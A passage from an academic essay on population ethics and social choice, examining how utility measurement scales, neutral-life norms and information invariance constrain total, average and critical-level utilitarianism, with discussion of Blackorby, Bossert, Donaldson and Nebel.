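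This is a good reason to doubt full separability, but the impossibility result needs only a much weaker form. It is enough to require separability for unaffected people who have no morally significant relationship with anyone the choice affects. All three steps of the proof still work when the added person has no such relationship with anybody, perhaps because they are the sole inhabitant of a remote planet. The critical level for an isolated person would then be the same in every case, which invariance rules out as before. Someone who cares about inequality within communities therefore still needs a fixed zero, unless there is no utility level at which adding an isolated person is a matter of indifference.

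Averaging within groups is another attempt to stop the Egyptians' welfare from affecting the decision. The philosopher Grill proposes averaging the lifetime welfare of people born in the same period, then adding up the averages. Tarsney and colleagues reply that an ancient Mesoamerican deciding whether to have a child would still have to consider how well off people in Egypt were at the time.

They also show that the proposal can favour making everyone worse off. Suppose two people with utilities of 21 and 31 are born in the first period and one person with a utility of 11 is born in the second. The averages are 26 and 11, which sum to 37. If the person at 21 is instead born in the second period and everyone's utility is 1 lower, the averages become 30 and 15, which sum to 45. The proposal also still needs a fixed zero. Adding a constant to everyone's utility adds that constant to the sum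 once for every period in which someone is born, so the ranking of two outcomes can reverse if they differ in the number of such periods.

### Adding bad lives

Averaging has troubling implications for lives that are bad for the people living them. Suppose the neutral level is zero and two people are at −10. Adding a third person at −5 raises the average to about −8.3, so the addition counts as an improvement under averaging, even though the new person's life is bad and nobody else benefits.

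Under full comparability, this problem affects every rule that satisfies strong Pareto and has critical levels, not just averaging. We saw that, without a fixed zero, the critical level of a population whose members are all at k must be k. If k is below neutral, adding someone slightly above k is an improvement even if that person's life is bad. Suppose two people are at −10 and we add a third at −5. Adding 20 to every utility puts the first two at 10 and the third at 15. A rule whose verdicts don't change under such shifts can't treat the third life as bad at −5 and good at 15.

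Averaging can even favour adding a bad life over adding good ones. Tarsney and colleagues start with ten people at 10. Adding one person at −1 gives an average of 9, while adding two people at 1 gives an average of 8.5, so averaging favours the first addition. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius named this the sadistic conclusion. In their 2001 paper, Blackorby and colleagues use the name for a different comparison, between a whole population with only bad lives and one with only good lives. Averaging never favours the bad lives in that comparison, but critical-level utilitarianism with a positive critical level sometimes does. At a critical level of 30, one person at −30 has a value of −60 and four people at 10 have a value of −80, so the bad life ranks higher.

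Averaging has the advantage of avoiding the repugnant conclusion, because adding barely good lives to a population of excellent ones lowers the average. But it does so by ignoring population size. As the 2001 paper points out, averaging ranks a population of any size in which everyone is equally well off below a single person who is very slightly better off.

### Rules that look at the worst off

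Maximin, which ranks outcomes by the utility of the worst-off person, needs neither a fixed zero nor a common unit. The argument about critical levels does not apply to it because it violates strong Pareto. If Ana is at 5 and Ben's utility rises from 8 to 20, maximin ranks the two outcomes as equally good. For the same reason, an outcome can have many critical levels. Adding a person to a population whose worst-off member is at 5 makes no difference if the new person is at 5, 50 or 500.

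Under maximin, adding someone at −5 to two people at −10 is neither an improvement nor a loss, and creating an excellent life is never an improvement.

Leximin restores strong Pareto by moving on to the next-worst-off person whenever there is a tie. It satisfies all of Maskin's conditions except continuity. Suppose one outcome has two people at 5 and 100, and another has both people slightly above 5. Leximin favours the second outcome however small the improvement to the worst-off person is, but it favours the first if there is no improvement. Extending leximin to populations of different sizes doesn't avoid the problem with bad lives. Since leximin satisfies strong Pareto, any extension with critical levels must set the critical level for people at −10 to −10.

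Risk creates a further difficulty for averaging and maximin. Versions of both rules that rank uncertain prospects by their expected value violate the dominance principle in *Expectational Total Utilitarianism Is Implied by Social and Individual Dominance* (2023). This principle is a weakened form of stochastic dominance, the idea that a prospect is better if it offers better chances of doing well.

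### Rules without critical levels

The impossibility theorem assumes that at least one outcome has a critical level. If we deny this and keep separability, a rule that ranks every pair of outcomes must take one of two extreme positions: adding a person always improves an outcome, or it always makes it worse. Suppose that adding a person at some level x improves some outcome. By separability, adding a person at x improves every outcome. By invariance, so does adding a person at a + b·x, which can be any level. The same reasoning applies if adding a person at x makes some outcome worse.

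If adding a person is always an improvement and the rule is utilitarian for populations of the same size, four people at −100 are better than three people at 100. The four have a total of −400, so they are as good as three people at 100 and a fourth at −700. This second population is better than the three people alone, because it adds a person. If adding a person always makes things worse, three people at −100 are better than four people at 100, by similar reasoning.

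Both rules satisfy anonymity, strong Pareto, continuity within each population size, separability and invariance, so the impossibility does depend on assuming that a critical level exists. It is hard to imagine anyone accepting either rule, though. A less drastic option is to leave some additions unranked.

### A related result about incomes

A similar problem affects policy evaluation based on people's incomes. Economists sometimes want a ranking of income distributions that agrees with a ranking of well-being whatever the prices of goods, partly so that cost-benefit tests give consistent results. In *Price-Independent Welfare Prescriptions and Population Size* (1997; journal version 1999), Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson ask what this requires when a policy can change the number of people, as public-health and infrastructure projects often do.

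If all prices and incomes double, everyone can buy what they could before, so nobody's utility changes. Since the ranking of incomes must be the same at all prices, it must stay the same when we multiply every income by the same number. The critical income, at which adding a person leaves the outcome equally good, must then be multiplied by that number too.

Suppose that at current prices a neutral life requires an income of 10,000, and that the critical income for a population with 40,000 each is 20,000. For the same number of people with 10,000 each, at the same prices, the critical income must be 5,000. Adding a person with an income of 6,000 would then be an improvement, although that person's life is not worth living. The proof works for any population that has a critical income, because the critical income falls below the neutral one when people's incomes are small enough. Blackorby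 and colleagues also cover the case in which no critical income exists, and conclude that a price-independent rule must either oppose every addition, however good the person's life, or favour adding some people whose lives are not worth living.

They obtain this result even though they assume that utilities are fully measurable and comparable. Income also has a zero that doesn't depend on the choice of currency. But an income of zero is not the income of a neutral life, so multiplying all incomes by the same number can move people across the neutral level. A rule can therefore go wrong even with a fixed zero if it doesn't account for where neutral lives are on the scale.

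## Fixing the zero with a neutral life

Total utilitarianism needs a zero that marks the same kind of life on every acceptable scale. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (1999) provide one by limiting the utility profiles to which a rule must apply. A utility profile contains one utility function per person, which assigns a number to every outcome in which that person exists. Theorists usually want a rule to work for every possible profile, but with a norm for neutrality, it has to work only for profiles that set a neutral life at zero for everyone.

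The norm refers to a kind of life, so we can apply it to any scale on which we can find that life. Suppose a neutral life is at 20 on Ana's scale and at −3 on Ben's. This profile violates the norm, but subtracting 20 from all of Ana's utilities and adding 3 to all of Ben's gives one that satisfies it. A life at 26 on Ana's old scale moves to 6, and a life at 2 on Ben's moves to 5.

Under unit comparability, leaving out profiles doesn't ignore any of the ways people's lives could go, because the same subtraction turns any excluded profile into an equivalent one that the norm allows. We could instead keep all the profiles and change the rule to add up uᵢ − ηᵢ, where ηᵢ is the utility of a neutral life on person i's scale. Any constant added to a person's scale then cancels, as it did in Raschka's approach. Blackorby and colleagues (2005) likewise note that neutral lives can have a number other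 than zero if we adjust the definitions of the rules to match.

### What one norm adds

Once we adopt the norm, a transformation is admissible only if it keeps every neutral life at zero. Under unit comparability, person i's utility uᵢ can become aᵢ + b·uᵢ, where b is positive. This moves a neutral life from 0 to aᵢ, so aᵢ must be zero for everyone, and we can only multiply all utilities by the same b. The result is a ratio scale common to everybody, which is enough for total utilitarianism because multiplying every total by b doesn't change which is largest. Starting from full comparability leads to the same scale.

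A shared unit and a zero set at a neutral life also make people's utility levels comparable if neutral lives are equally good for everyone. This removes the contradiction about person 1 and person 2, because adding 2 to only person 2's utilities would move that person's neutral life away from zero.

One norm achieves much less without unit comparability. Suppose utility is only cardinal, meaning that we can compare the sizes of one person's gains and losses, but not with anyone else's. Each person's utility uᵢ can then be rescaled to aᵢ + bᵢ·uᵢ, with its own zero and unit. The norm removes aᵢ but leaves bᵢ, so each person has their own ratio scale, and the scales have only their zero in common.

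Even a fixed-population utilitarian cannot use such scales. Suppose Ana and Ben have utilities of 6 and 2 in one outcome and 3 and 4 in another. The totals are 8 and 7. If we multiply Ben's utilities by 3, the totals become 12 and 15, and the ranking reverses. List (2002), in *Are Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility Indeterminate?*, explains that we can still tell whether each person is above, at or below zero, and therefore that someone above zero is better off than someone below it, but not which of two people above zero is better off.

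Anonymity and weak Pareto still conflict when different people exist. By weak Pareto, person 1 alone at 2 is better than person 1 alone at 1. By anonymity, person 1 alone at 1 is as good as person 2 alone at 1, so person 1 alone at 2 is better than person 2 alone at 1. Multiplying person 2's utilities by 3 puts person 2 at 3, and by the same reasoning the outcome with person 2 is now better.

Tungodden (1998), in *Social choices with independent norm levels*, combines a single norm with even less information, ordinal utility, which gives only the order of each person's possible lives. Any increasing transformation that keeps zero in place is then admissible, so a life at 6 could just as well be at 600 or 0.06. One could still subtract the number of lives below neutral from the number above it, but that rule would be indifferent to raising everyone from a barely good life to a wonderful one,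 which violates weak Pareto.

| Information before the norm | Transformations left after the norm | Is the total utilitarian ranking stable? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinal, no comparisons between people | Any increasing function for each person that keeps 0 at 0 | No |
| Cardinal, no comparisons between people | uᵢ becomes bᵢ·uᵢ | No |
| Unit comparability | uᵢ becomes b·uᵢ | Yes |
| Full comparability | uᵢ becomes b·uᵢ | Yes |
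| Unit comparability with a natural unit | None | Yes |

The last row concerns the natural unit of well-being discussed earlier, which fixes b at 1. Together, this unit and a neutral zero make every utility number meaningful.

### Why a ratio scale excludes a positive critical level

A common ratio scale is enough for total utilitarianism but not for the rule that Blackorby and his co-authors prefer. With neutral lives at zero and a critical level of 1, three people at 4 are better than two people at 5, by 9 to 8, as before. A ratio scale permits multiplying every utility by 0.4, which puts the two people at 2 each and the three at 1.6 each. If the critical level stays at 1, the values become 2 × (2 − 1) = 2 and 3 × (1.6 − 1) = 1.8, so the smaller population is now better.

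The neutral level has not moved, but a life at 1 on the new scale is as good as a life at 2.5 on the old one. Keeping the critical level at 1 after changing the unit therefore has the same effect as raising it from 1 to 2.5 on the old scale.

The general argument resembles the one for a common scale without a fixed zero. Separability across populations implies that if any outcome has a critical level α, every outcome has the same one. If we change the unit by multiplying all utilities by a positive number b, invariance implies that bα is also a critical level. Strong Pareto allows only one, so bα = α for every positive b, and setting b to 2 gives α = 0. The invariance assumption therefore helps rule out every critical level except the neutral one, even though it concerns only measurement and not whether adding barely good lives is an improvement.

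A rule that violates separability can have positive critical levels if they rise and fall in proportion to people's utilities. One example divides the total by the square root of the number of people. Four people at 10 have a value of 40/√4 = 20, and adding a fifth at about 4.7 leaves that value unchanged, so the critical level is about 4.7. Changing the unit changes this critical level by the same factor. But like averaging, this rule can count adding a bad life as an improvement. For four people at −10, the critical level is about −4.7, so adding someone at −4 counts as an improvement.

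A ratio scale also restricts rules that give priority to the worse off by adding up transformed utilities. If a neutral life has utility zero and the ranking must not depend on the unit, the transformation has to turn a positive utility u into uʳ and a negative one into −β(−u)ʳ, where r and β are positive. Blackorby and Bossert call these rules global means of order r. Total utilitarianism is the case where r and β are both 1.

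Choosing r = ½ and β = 1 gives priority to the worse off among people with good lives. Moving someone from 0 to 1 adds 1 to the transformed total, while moving someone from 99 to 100 adds about 0.05. Below neutral, this choice wrongly gives the least priority to the most miserable people, since moving someone from −1 to 0 adds 1, while moving someone from −100 to −99 adds only about 0.05. With r at 1 and β above 1, losses below neutral count more than losses above it, but someone at −100 has no priority over someone at −1. Nebel mentions that one drawback of requiring invariance on a ratio scale is that it excludes otherwise reasonable priority views.

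### The two-norm theorem

Blackorby and his co-authors remove these restrictions by adding a second norm. The first norm gives a neutral life the number zero, and the second gives the number one to an excellent life, or to one that is satisfactory to some specified degree. In their handbook chapter, they prove that the two norms together make every utility number meaningful, even if utility is only cardinal to begin with.

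The proof takes two steps. Without comparisons between people, the admissible transformations are aᵢ + bᵢ·uᵢ.

1. A neutral life must stay at 0, so aᵢ + bᵢ·0 = 0 and therefore aᵢ = 0.
2. An excellent life must stay at 1, so bᵢ·1 = 1 and therefore bᵢ = 1.

The only transformation left changes nothing, so information invariance no longer excludes any rule. To put a life on the new scale, we divide its distance from neutral by the distance between a neutral and an excellent life. If a neutral life is at 20 and an excellent one at 70 on Ana's original scale, a life at 45 becomes (45 − 20)/(70 − 20) = 0.5. If Ben's neutral and excellent lives are at −3 and 5, a life at 3 on his scale becomes 6/8 = 0.75. Ben is then better off than Ana by a quarter of the distance from a neutral to an excellent life.

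A critical level of 0.1 now refers to a particular quality of life, one tenth of the way from neutral to excellent. Suppose an excellent life was at 10 in the example comparing two people at 5 with three at 4. Dividing by 10 gives the two-norm scale, which puts the people at 0.5 and 0.4 and the old critical level of 1 at 0.1. The smaller population is then worth 0.8 and the larger 0.9. Multiplying the original utilities by 0.4 first would also have moved an excellent life to 4, and dividing by 4 would have given the same 0.5 and 0.4.

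We calibrate thermometers in much the same way. If we mark where the mercury stands in melting ice and in boiling water, we can compare the readings of two thermometers with different markings. But both thermometers really are at the same temperature in the ice, whereas to use the two norms we have to assume that a neutral life is as good for one person as for another, and that the same is true of an excellent life.

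The second assumption is demanding. Perhaps the distance from a neutral to an excellent life is twice as large for Ana as for Ben, because she is capable of much deeper enjoyment. A policy that raises her utility by 0.2 and lowers his by 0.3 then appears to do more harm than good. But measured in Ben's units, Ana gains 0.4, so the policy does more good than harm. The theorem guarantees that the numbers have a definite meaning, but not that the norms we chose make different people's lives comparable.

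Other pairs of fixed points have the same formal effect. List describes a proposal by the philosopher Daniel Hausman for the case where utility means preference satisfaction. It assigns 1 to the satisfaction of each person's top preference and 0 to that of the bottom one. Two people who get what they most want are then equally well off, even if one has modest hopes and the other has grand ones. Hausman denies that utility in this sense is what utilitarian welfare economics needs. Tungodden (1999), in *Norms and Informational Environments in Social Choices*, proves that cardinal utility and a single fuzzy norm yield very rich information, but that only a very strong normalization produces an absolute scale, on which every number is meaningful.

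### The case for a critical level above neutral

The second norm would be unnecessary if the critical level were the neutral level. Blackorby and his co-authors want the critical level to be higher in order to avoid the repugnant conclusion, which total utilitarianism implies. Ten billion people at utility 100 have a total utility of one trillion, so total utilitarianism ranks any population of more than ten trillion people at utility 0.1 as better.

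With a critical level of 1, each life at 0.1 contributes −0.9, so no number of such lives can outweigh the ten billion good ones. But a life at 1.1, just above the critical level, contributes 0.1, so a little over 9.9 trillion of them are better than ten billion lives at 100. Whether this is more acceptable than the original conclusion depends on how good a life at 1.1 is. A critical level very close to neutral would formally avoid the repugnant conclusion without removing what troubled Parfit.

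A positive critical level violates a principle that the philosopher Sikora called Pareto plus, which says that adding anyone above neutrality is an improvement if nobody else is affected. Given strong Pareto and the existence of critical levels, Pareto plus holds exactly when no critical level is positive. If some outcome had a critical level of 1, adding a person at 0.5 would make it worse.

Giving up utilitarianism does not make it possible to keep Pareto plus and avoid the repugnant conclusion. Blackorby and colleagues show that the two conflict if we also accept anonymity and two modest conditions. One is that raising everybody from one equal level to a higher equal level is an improvement. The other is that an equal distribution is at least as good as any unequal one with the same total. The argument is easiest to follow with ten people at 10:

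1. Add 90 people at 1. Their lives are good and nobody else is affected, so by Pareto plus the outcome improves.
2. The total is now 190, an average of 1.9. Giving all 100 people a utility of 1.9 is at least as good as the unequal distribution.
3. Giving all 100 people a utility of 2 is better still.

So 100 people at 2 are better than ten people at 10. The argument also works for any other level between neutral and 10, because we can add enough people even closer to neutral to bring the average below that level.

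Since the other conditions are hard to reject, the choice is mainly between accepting the repugnant conclusion and giving up Pareto plus. Blackorby and his co-authors give up Pareto plus, in line with their view that people who never exist have no interests. That view removes one reason for the principle but doesn't show that the principle is false, since someone could think good lives make the world better without thinking that anyone gains by being created. A positive critical level can also rank adding a bad life above adding several good ones, as in the earlier example with a critical level of 30. Raising α makes the populations that can outweigh excellent lives less disturbing, but it also widens the range of good lives whose addition counts as a loss.

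In *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem* (2003), Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson require the critical level to be at least zero, the neutral level, so that adding a person with a bad life is never an improvement. They also use the critical level to evaluate choices that might or might not bring someone into existence. In their example, person 1 has a utility of 10 in one possible state of the world and 20 in another, and person 2 exists only in the first state, with a utility of 12. They treat this prospect as equally good as one in which person 2 also exists in the second state, at the critical level. They can then compare the prospect with others without claiming that person 2 gains or loses by existing.

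### Does zero have to mark a neutral life?

If we put zero at the critical level, as Hammond and Dasgupta do, a positive critical level needs only one norm. In the example with a critical level of 1, subtracting 1 from every utility puts a life at the critical level at zero. The two people then have 4 each and the three have 3 each, for totals of 8 and 9. Multiplying every utility by 0.4 changes the totals to 3.2 and 3.6, so the larger population is still better. A neutral life moves from −1 to −0.4, but the ranking doesn't depend on where neutral lives are.

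Nebel says that a ratio scale rules out theories on which adding barely good lives is bad. This is true only if zero marks a neutral life, because the proof that α must be zero works whatever kind of life we put at zero. With one norm and separability, the critical level must be the level the norm fixes. Only someone who thinks, as total utilitarians do, that the neutral and critical levels are the same can set that level at a neutral life.

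The choice of zero also affects what it means to call a theory utilitarian. *Consequentialist demographic norms and parenting rights* (Hammond, 1988) derives classical utilitarianism for populations of varying size from assumptions that include consistency over time and the irrelevance of distant ancestors. According to Blackorby and colleagues, Hammond's zero is above neutrality, so his rule is what they call critical-level utilitarianism with a positive critical level. To avoid the repugnant conclusion, Hammond prefers to recognise that potential parents have legitimate interests in the size of their families.

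Putting zero at the critical level requires less information, but we must then answer the ethical question before we can assign any numbers. Suppose a total utilitarian and a defender of a positive critical level agree completely about how good Cara's life is for her. If each puts zero at their own critical level, one may give her life a positive number and the other a negative number, because the numbers then depend on their ethical views as well as on how good her life is for her.

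We also could not tell from Cara's negative number whether her life is bad for her or merely not good enough to improve the outcome. Without that information, we couldn't state Pareto plus or the repugnant conclusion, or check whether the critical level is above neutrality. A neutral zero lets people who disagree about α use the same numbers, which seems to me a good reason to prefer it even though it requires a second norm.

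### Is a norm just a richer scale?

Blackorby and his co-authors present norms as a way to obtain more information without assuming a more informative scale at the start. Nebel doubts that this really differs from assuming such a scale, because once we restrict the profiles, a rule behaves as if well-being were measurable on a more informative scale than it actually is. He also asks what justifies considering only the profiles that respect a particular normalization.

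The formal part of this objection is correct, since unit comparability with a neutral zero permits exactly the same transformations as a ratio scale. If there is a fact about which lives are neutral, we can build it into the utility scale or add it later as a norm, and the rankings will be the same. But this doesn't weaken the claim that total utilitarianism needs a fixed zero, because both descriptions require the same extra information. Describing it as a norm makes clear that we have to find out which lives are neutral.

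Justifying the norm is harder, because the proofs work for bad norms as well as good ones. If we assigned zero to a life at the average level of well-being in each person's own country, every aᵢ would disappear just as before, and the result would be formally indistinguishable from a common ratio scale. But an average life in a rich country would have the same number as an average life in a very poor one, so anonymity would require us to treat unequal lives as equally good. There is also no reason why the national average should be the level above which adding a person is an improvement. A defensible norm must therefore assign zero to lives that are equally good for the people living them, at a level that matters for whether adding a person is an improvement.

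List offers the most promising defence of choosing such a norm. He argues that observable evidence cannot settle how one person's utility compares with another's, and he likens this to the philosopher W. V. Quine's thesis that incompatible translations of a speaker's words can fit all the evidence equally well. We can still translate because long-standing conventions rule out most of the candidates. List proposes choosing among rival assignments of utility in a similar way, by giving certain states of affairs normative significance, which makes the choice neither purely empirical nor arbitrary.

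His argument is about utility as a subjective mental state, which is narrower than how good a life is overall, but we can reply to Nebel in the same way. We choose the profiles in which neutral lives are at zero because the difference between a life that is good for someone and one that is bad for them matters ethically, whereas the national average does not.

The comparison with translation fails if the norm is only a convention. Speakers can adopt almost any convention as long as they share it, but two societies that placed neutrality at 1 and at 3 on the same scale would disagree about whether two people at 5 are better than three at 4. Agreement within each society wouldn't show which ranking was right. The norm therefore needs support from an account of what makes a life neutral, unless, as Nebel argues, ethical rankings need not be invariant.

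## Whether the limits of measurement bind ethics

Nobody thinks that switching from one utility scale to another could make a population better or worse. Information invariance therefore seems hard to deny, and all the impossibility results so far depend on it. But the condition social choice theorists use in their proofs is stronger than this idea, so it may be possible to reject the condition without making ethics depend on an arbitrary choice of numbers.

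### A new unit or better lives

Suppose Ana and Ben each had a utility of 5 and now have 10. Either their lives have become twice as good, or someone has halved the unit. Sen pointed out in 1977 that information invariance covers both cases. He thought it reasonable that a smaller unit should leave the social ranking unchanged, but "quite a restriction" to require the same of a real improvement. For instance, an ethical theory might give more weight to equality when people are badly off, so a real improvement could change its ranking.

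A conventional rule treats the two cases alike because its only input is a list of utilities for each outcome. If the lists are the same, the rule must give the same ranking, whatever the numbers stand for. Morreau and Weymark (2016), in *Measurement Scales and Welfarist Social Choice*, develop Sen's point with a rule that has a minimum acceptable level of well-being. If everybody in both outcomes reaches that level, the rule ranks the outcomes by total utility, and otherwise by the utility of the worst-off person.

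| Situation | First outcome | Second outcome | Minimum acceptable level | Better outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 40 and 70 | 50 and 50 | 25 | First |
| Everyone is half as well off | 20 and 35 | 25 and 25 | 25 | Second |
| Same lives as in the second row, with the unit halved | 40 and 70 | 50 and 50 | 50 | Second |

The first and third rows contain the same utilities but different rankings, so no conventional rule can produce both. Yet both rankings are reasonable. If utility were life expectancy, the first row would be in years and the third in half-years, and 40 years is not the same as 40 half-years.

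Morreau and Weymark therefore let the rule take account of the scale as well as the numbers, so it may rank the same lists of utilities differently on different scales. Information invariance requires only that the rankings agree when two lists describe the same lives. We can choose any ranking for one scale, and the requirement then determines the ranking for every other. This greatly weakens d'Aspremont and Gevers's theorem, because invariance no longer excludes every rule except adding up utilities, though anonymity and strong Pareto still apply on each scale. The paper deals with a fixed population, but Morreau and Weymark say the analysis extends easily to populations of different sizes.

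### Attaching units to well-being

In *Utils and Shmutils*, Nebel (2021) objects that this proposal seems to give up on finding one rule that works whichever scale we use. He would rather treat well-being as physicists treat mass or time, as a quantity with a unit. A critical level would then be, say, 3 utils instead of the number 3. If a util equals 10 shmutils, the same critical level is 30 shmutils, and the choice of unit doesn't affect the ranking.

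Suppose trees start at 1 metre and double in height every year. Ann grows one tree for a year and another for two years, while Bob grows two trees for 21 months each. Ann's trees have an average height of 3 metres and Bob's about 3.4. If each tree grew for twelve times as long, Ann's trees would have the greater average height. The ranking reverses because the trees grow for longer, which does not show that time has a natural unit. The law of growth contains a constant, the doubling time, which we can write as 1 year or 12 months.

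An ethical rule can contain a constant in the same way. Suppose the critical level is between 1 and 10 utils, and Ann, the only person who exists, is at 10. Adding Bob at 1 makes the outcome worse. If both were ten times as well off, adding Bob at 10 would make the outcome better. A critical-level utilitarian can accept both judgments without believing in a natural unit of well-being, because Bob's life is much better in the second case.

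### A rule with a special level

In *Ethics without numbers*, Nebel's rules rank distributions of well-being without using numbers. A distribution lists how well off each person is. We specify what information is available by describing the relations between levels of well-being. Under full comparability, for example, we can say that one interval between levels is twice as large as another. The levels have no zero or unit, because those belong to the numbers we may use to represent them.

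A rule can then pick out one level, θ, and rank outcomes by adding up everyone's distance from it, counting distances below θ as negative. This is critical-level utilitarianism with θ as the critical level. It can compare populations of different sizes, because everyone in an outcome has a distance from θ even if they don't exist in the other outcome. Nebel also allows versions that first transform the levels, for instance to give more weight to people below θ.

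The table uses the earlier example of two people at 5 and three people at 4, with θ at 1, to compare a change of scale with a real loss of well-being.

| Case | Two people | Three people | θ | Sum for the two | Sum for the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5 each | 4 each | 1 | 2 × 4 = 8 | 3 × 3 = 9 |
| Same lives, with 3 subtracted from every number | 2 each | 1 each | −2 | 2 × 4 = 8 | 3 × 3 = 9 |
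| Original scale, with everyone 3 units worse off | 2 each | 1 each | 1 | 2 × 1 = 2 | 3 × 0 = 0 |

In the second row, the number for θ moves from 1 to −2 along with all the others, so the distances stay the same and the larger population is still better. This works for any change of scale. If every utility u becomes a + b·u, then θ becomes a + b·θ, and each person's distance becomes

(a + b·u) − (a + b·θ) = b·(u − θ).

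Both sums are multiplied by the same positive number b, so the ranking never reverses. The third row has the figures that produced a reversal when we held the critical level at 1, but here they describe worse lives. Each of the three people is now exactly at the critical level, so the smaller population ranks higher.

The same reasoning blocks the impossibility theorem for a common scale without a fixed zero. That proof used invariance to derive a + b·α = α for a critical level α. In Nebel's framework, a + b·α is the number for the same level on the new scale, and it need not equal α. A rule can therefore satisfy separability across populations and have a fixed critical level even if the well-being scale has no meaningful zero. A positive critical level also doesn't need a second norm to fix the unit, since changing the unit changes the number for the critical level too.

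Nebel's approach also helps rules that give priority to the worse off. Earlier, the rule that adds up −e⁻ˣ reversed its ranking when we divided all the utilities by 10. Nebel would divide x by a constant amount of well-being, λ, before applying the exponential. If λ is 1 on the original scale, it is 0.1 on the new one, so the sums stay the same. The ranking reverses only if everyone's actual well-being is divided by 10.

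Nebel argues that a rule can have a special level without using more information than the scale provides. He gives the example of a rock collector who keeps only stones above a certain level on the Mohs scale, which only ranks minerals by hardness. The collector's policy doesn't make the scale more informative. Similarly, he argues, θ could be a brute fact about which distributions are better, without being special in any other respect.

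This reply works less well when we can't compare people's levels. Under unit comparability, Ana's levels and Ben's levels are separate sets, so we can't say that Ana and Ben are at the same level. The contradiction about person 1 and person 2 disappears, because the version of anonymity that produced it no longer makes sense. But the rule needs a special level for each person who might exist. If Ana's were set higher than Ben's, adding Ana would count for less than adding Ben, even if their lives were equally good. To rule out this bias, we would have to compare their levels. Nebel's framework removes the need for a meaningful zero more convincingly than it removes the need for comparable levels.

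### Automorphism Invariance

Nebel also asks what could justify the original requirement once we separate changes of scale from changes in well-being. He identifies a principle, Automorphism Invariance, that implies all the standard invariance conditions. An automorphism is a one-to-one mapping of the levels of well-being onto themselves that preserves every relation between them. Under full comparability, raising every level by the same interval is an automorphism, since it leaves the comparative sizes of all intervals unchanged. Automorphism Invariance requires a rule to rank outcomes the same way before and after we apply such a mapping to everyone's well-being.

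If we accept this principle under full comparability, the first and third rows of the last table must have the same ranking, even though everyone is worse off in the third. A rule with a fixed θ violates the principle because θ doesn't change when people's levels do. Averaging satisfies it, and the theorems that supported averaging apply again.

The first argument for the principle is about knowledge. Perhaps we can tell how well off someone is only by comparing their life with other lives. If everyone in every outcome were 3 units worse off than we think, these comparisons would be the same, so we could never detect the mistake. But a rule with a fixed θ might rank the outcomes differently in the two cases, and we could not know which ranking was correct.

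Nebel accepts that some ethical facts may be unknowable. Even if we could not detect such a shift, we would still know how to rank many outcomes. By strong Pareto, for example, an outcome that is better for everyone is better whatever the value of θ. He also holds that a confident judgment that one outcome is better than another can be evidence about people's well-being, so we need not first discover how well off people are and then apply a rule. If we are sure that three people at 4 are better than two at 5, we can infer that θ is below the break-even level of 2.

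This second reply shows how we could locate θ, but it has a drawback. Someone who thinks that the population of two is better will conclude that θ is above 2. Comparisons between lives are the same on both views, so if they are the only other evidence we have, we cannot tell which of us is right. The position of θ would then depend entirely on the judgments about populations that we hoped a theory would help us assess.

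The second argument is metaphysical. Some philosophers hold that it is impossible for everything to be twice as massive as it is, or two feet to the right of where it is, because nothing would distinguish that situation from the actual one. A uniform shift in well-being might likewise not be a real change. The third row of the table would then describe the same situation as the first, and it would be absurd to rank the outcomes differently.

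Nebel replies that the argument about mass starts from known laws of physics, which make a universal doubling undetectable. In ethics, we are still trying to find the correct laws. If they include a special level, a uniform shift can change which outcome is better. He adds that two possibilities can differ even if we cannot tell them apart, just as the real world differs from an illusion created by an evil demon even though we may be unable to tell which we are in.

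In his last reply, he grants that a uniform shift is metaphysically impossible. We could still be uncertain about which of two assignments of well-being is correct, just as someone ignorant of chemistry could wonder whether water is H₂O, although it could not have been anything else. A rule we apply under uncertainty can give different rankings for the two assignments, even if only one of them is possible.

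Nebel concedes that rules satisfying Automorphism Invariance are simpler, and that this counts in their favour. Some violations are very ugly. Suppose well-being is only ordinal and can't be compared between people. A rule could still select one utility function for each person and add up the numbers, in effect making every level special. Nebel compares this to ranking objects by the sum of their mass in grams and their height in inches. A single critical level is a much smaller departure from invariance. I think he is right that simplicity alone should not decide the matter, particularly since the simpler rule here is averaging, which can treat adding a miserable life as an improvement.

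### Does well-being have a sum?

Rejecting invariance allows us to add up distances from θ, but it does not show that people's well-being itself has a sum. In *Extensive measurement in social choice*, Nebel (2024) quotes Arrow, who said that he would like to be a utilitarian but wondered, "What are those objects we are adding up?"

*The Sum of Well-Being* (Nebel 2023) explains why we cannot answer this question from the numbers alone. If two systems are each at 2 °C, we can add the readings and get 4, but the systems do not have a combined temperature of 4 °C. The 4 is the sum of their distances from the freezing point of water. Levels on a scale without a natural zero are like points on a line without an origin, where we can add the distances between points but not the points themselves.

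The philosopher John Broome claimed in 2004 to obtain a ratio scale of well-being by choosing a level and calling it zero. Nebel objects that this yields only a ratio scale of distances from the chosen level. Suppose two lives are at 5 and 3. Their distances from 1 are 4 and 2, so the first seems twice as good as the second. Their distances from −1 are 6 and 4, so the first seems only one and a half times as good. Broome has suggested that the choice of zero is arbitrary, in which case we can't learn from either ratio how the two amounts of well-being compare. To obtain a ratio scale of well-being, we would have to show that lives at the chosen level contain zero well-being.

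Length has a true sum because we can lay two rods end to end, and the length of the combined rod is the sum of their lengths. Measurement theorists call this kind of measurement extensive. It requires five conditions, two of which are difficult for well-being:

- *Independence*: one rod is at least as long as another exactly when it is still at least as long after we attach the same third rod to both.
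- *The Archimedean condition*: no rod is infinitely longer than another, so enough copies of even a small difference in length will exceed any given length.

The other three conditions are that the ordering is transitive, that it ranks every pair of rods, and that grouping makes no difference when we join three rods. If all five hold, we can represent joining by addition, and only the unit is arbitrary. The zero is fixed, because anything that makes no difference when we join it to something else must have the value zero.

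For well-being, we would need something comparable to joining rods. Nebel considers several candidates.

The sum of Ana's and Ben's well-being might be the value of a single life made up of a stretch as good as Ana's whole life followed by a stretch as good as Ben's. Independence then implies that only the value of each stretch matters, not how the stretches fit together. But many people think a life that improves is better than one that declines, even if the two contain equally good parts in a different order. Years of training to be an astronaut may also be worth more if the person later goes into space. The Archimedean condition has the troubling implication that for any life, however long and wonderful, a long enough life made up of barely worthwhile stretches would be better.

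We could instead imagine one person living all of Ana's life and then all of Ben's, without remembering the first. This allows the parts of each life to interact, but it assumes that a person could survive the change between lives, which some theories of personal identity deny. It also implies that repeating a good life is always an improvement, although someone could be glad to have lived their life and not want to live it again and again. The order of the lives may also matter. Promoting justice in one life and destroying what one achieved in the next seems worse than causing injustice first and then spending a life repairing it.

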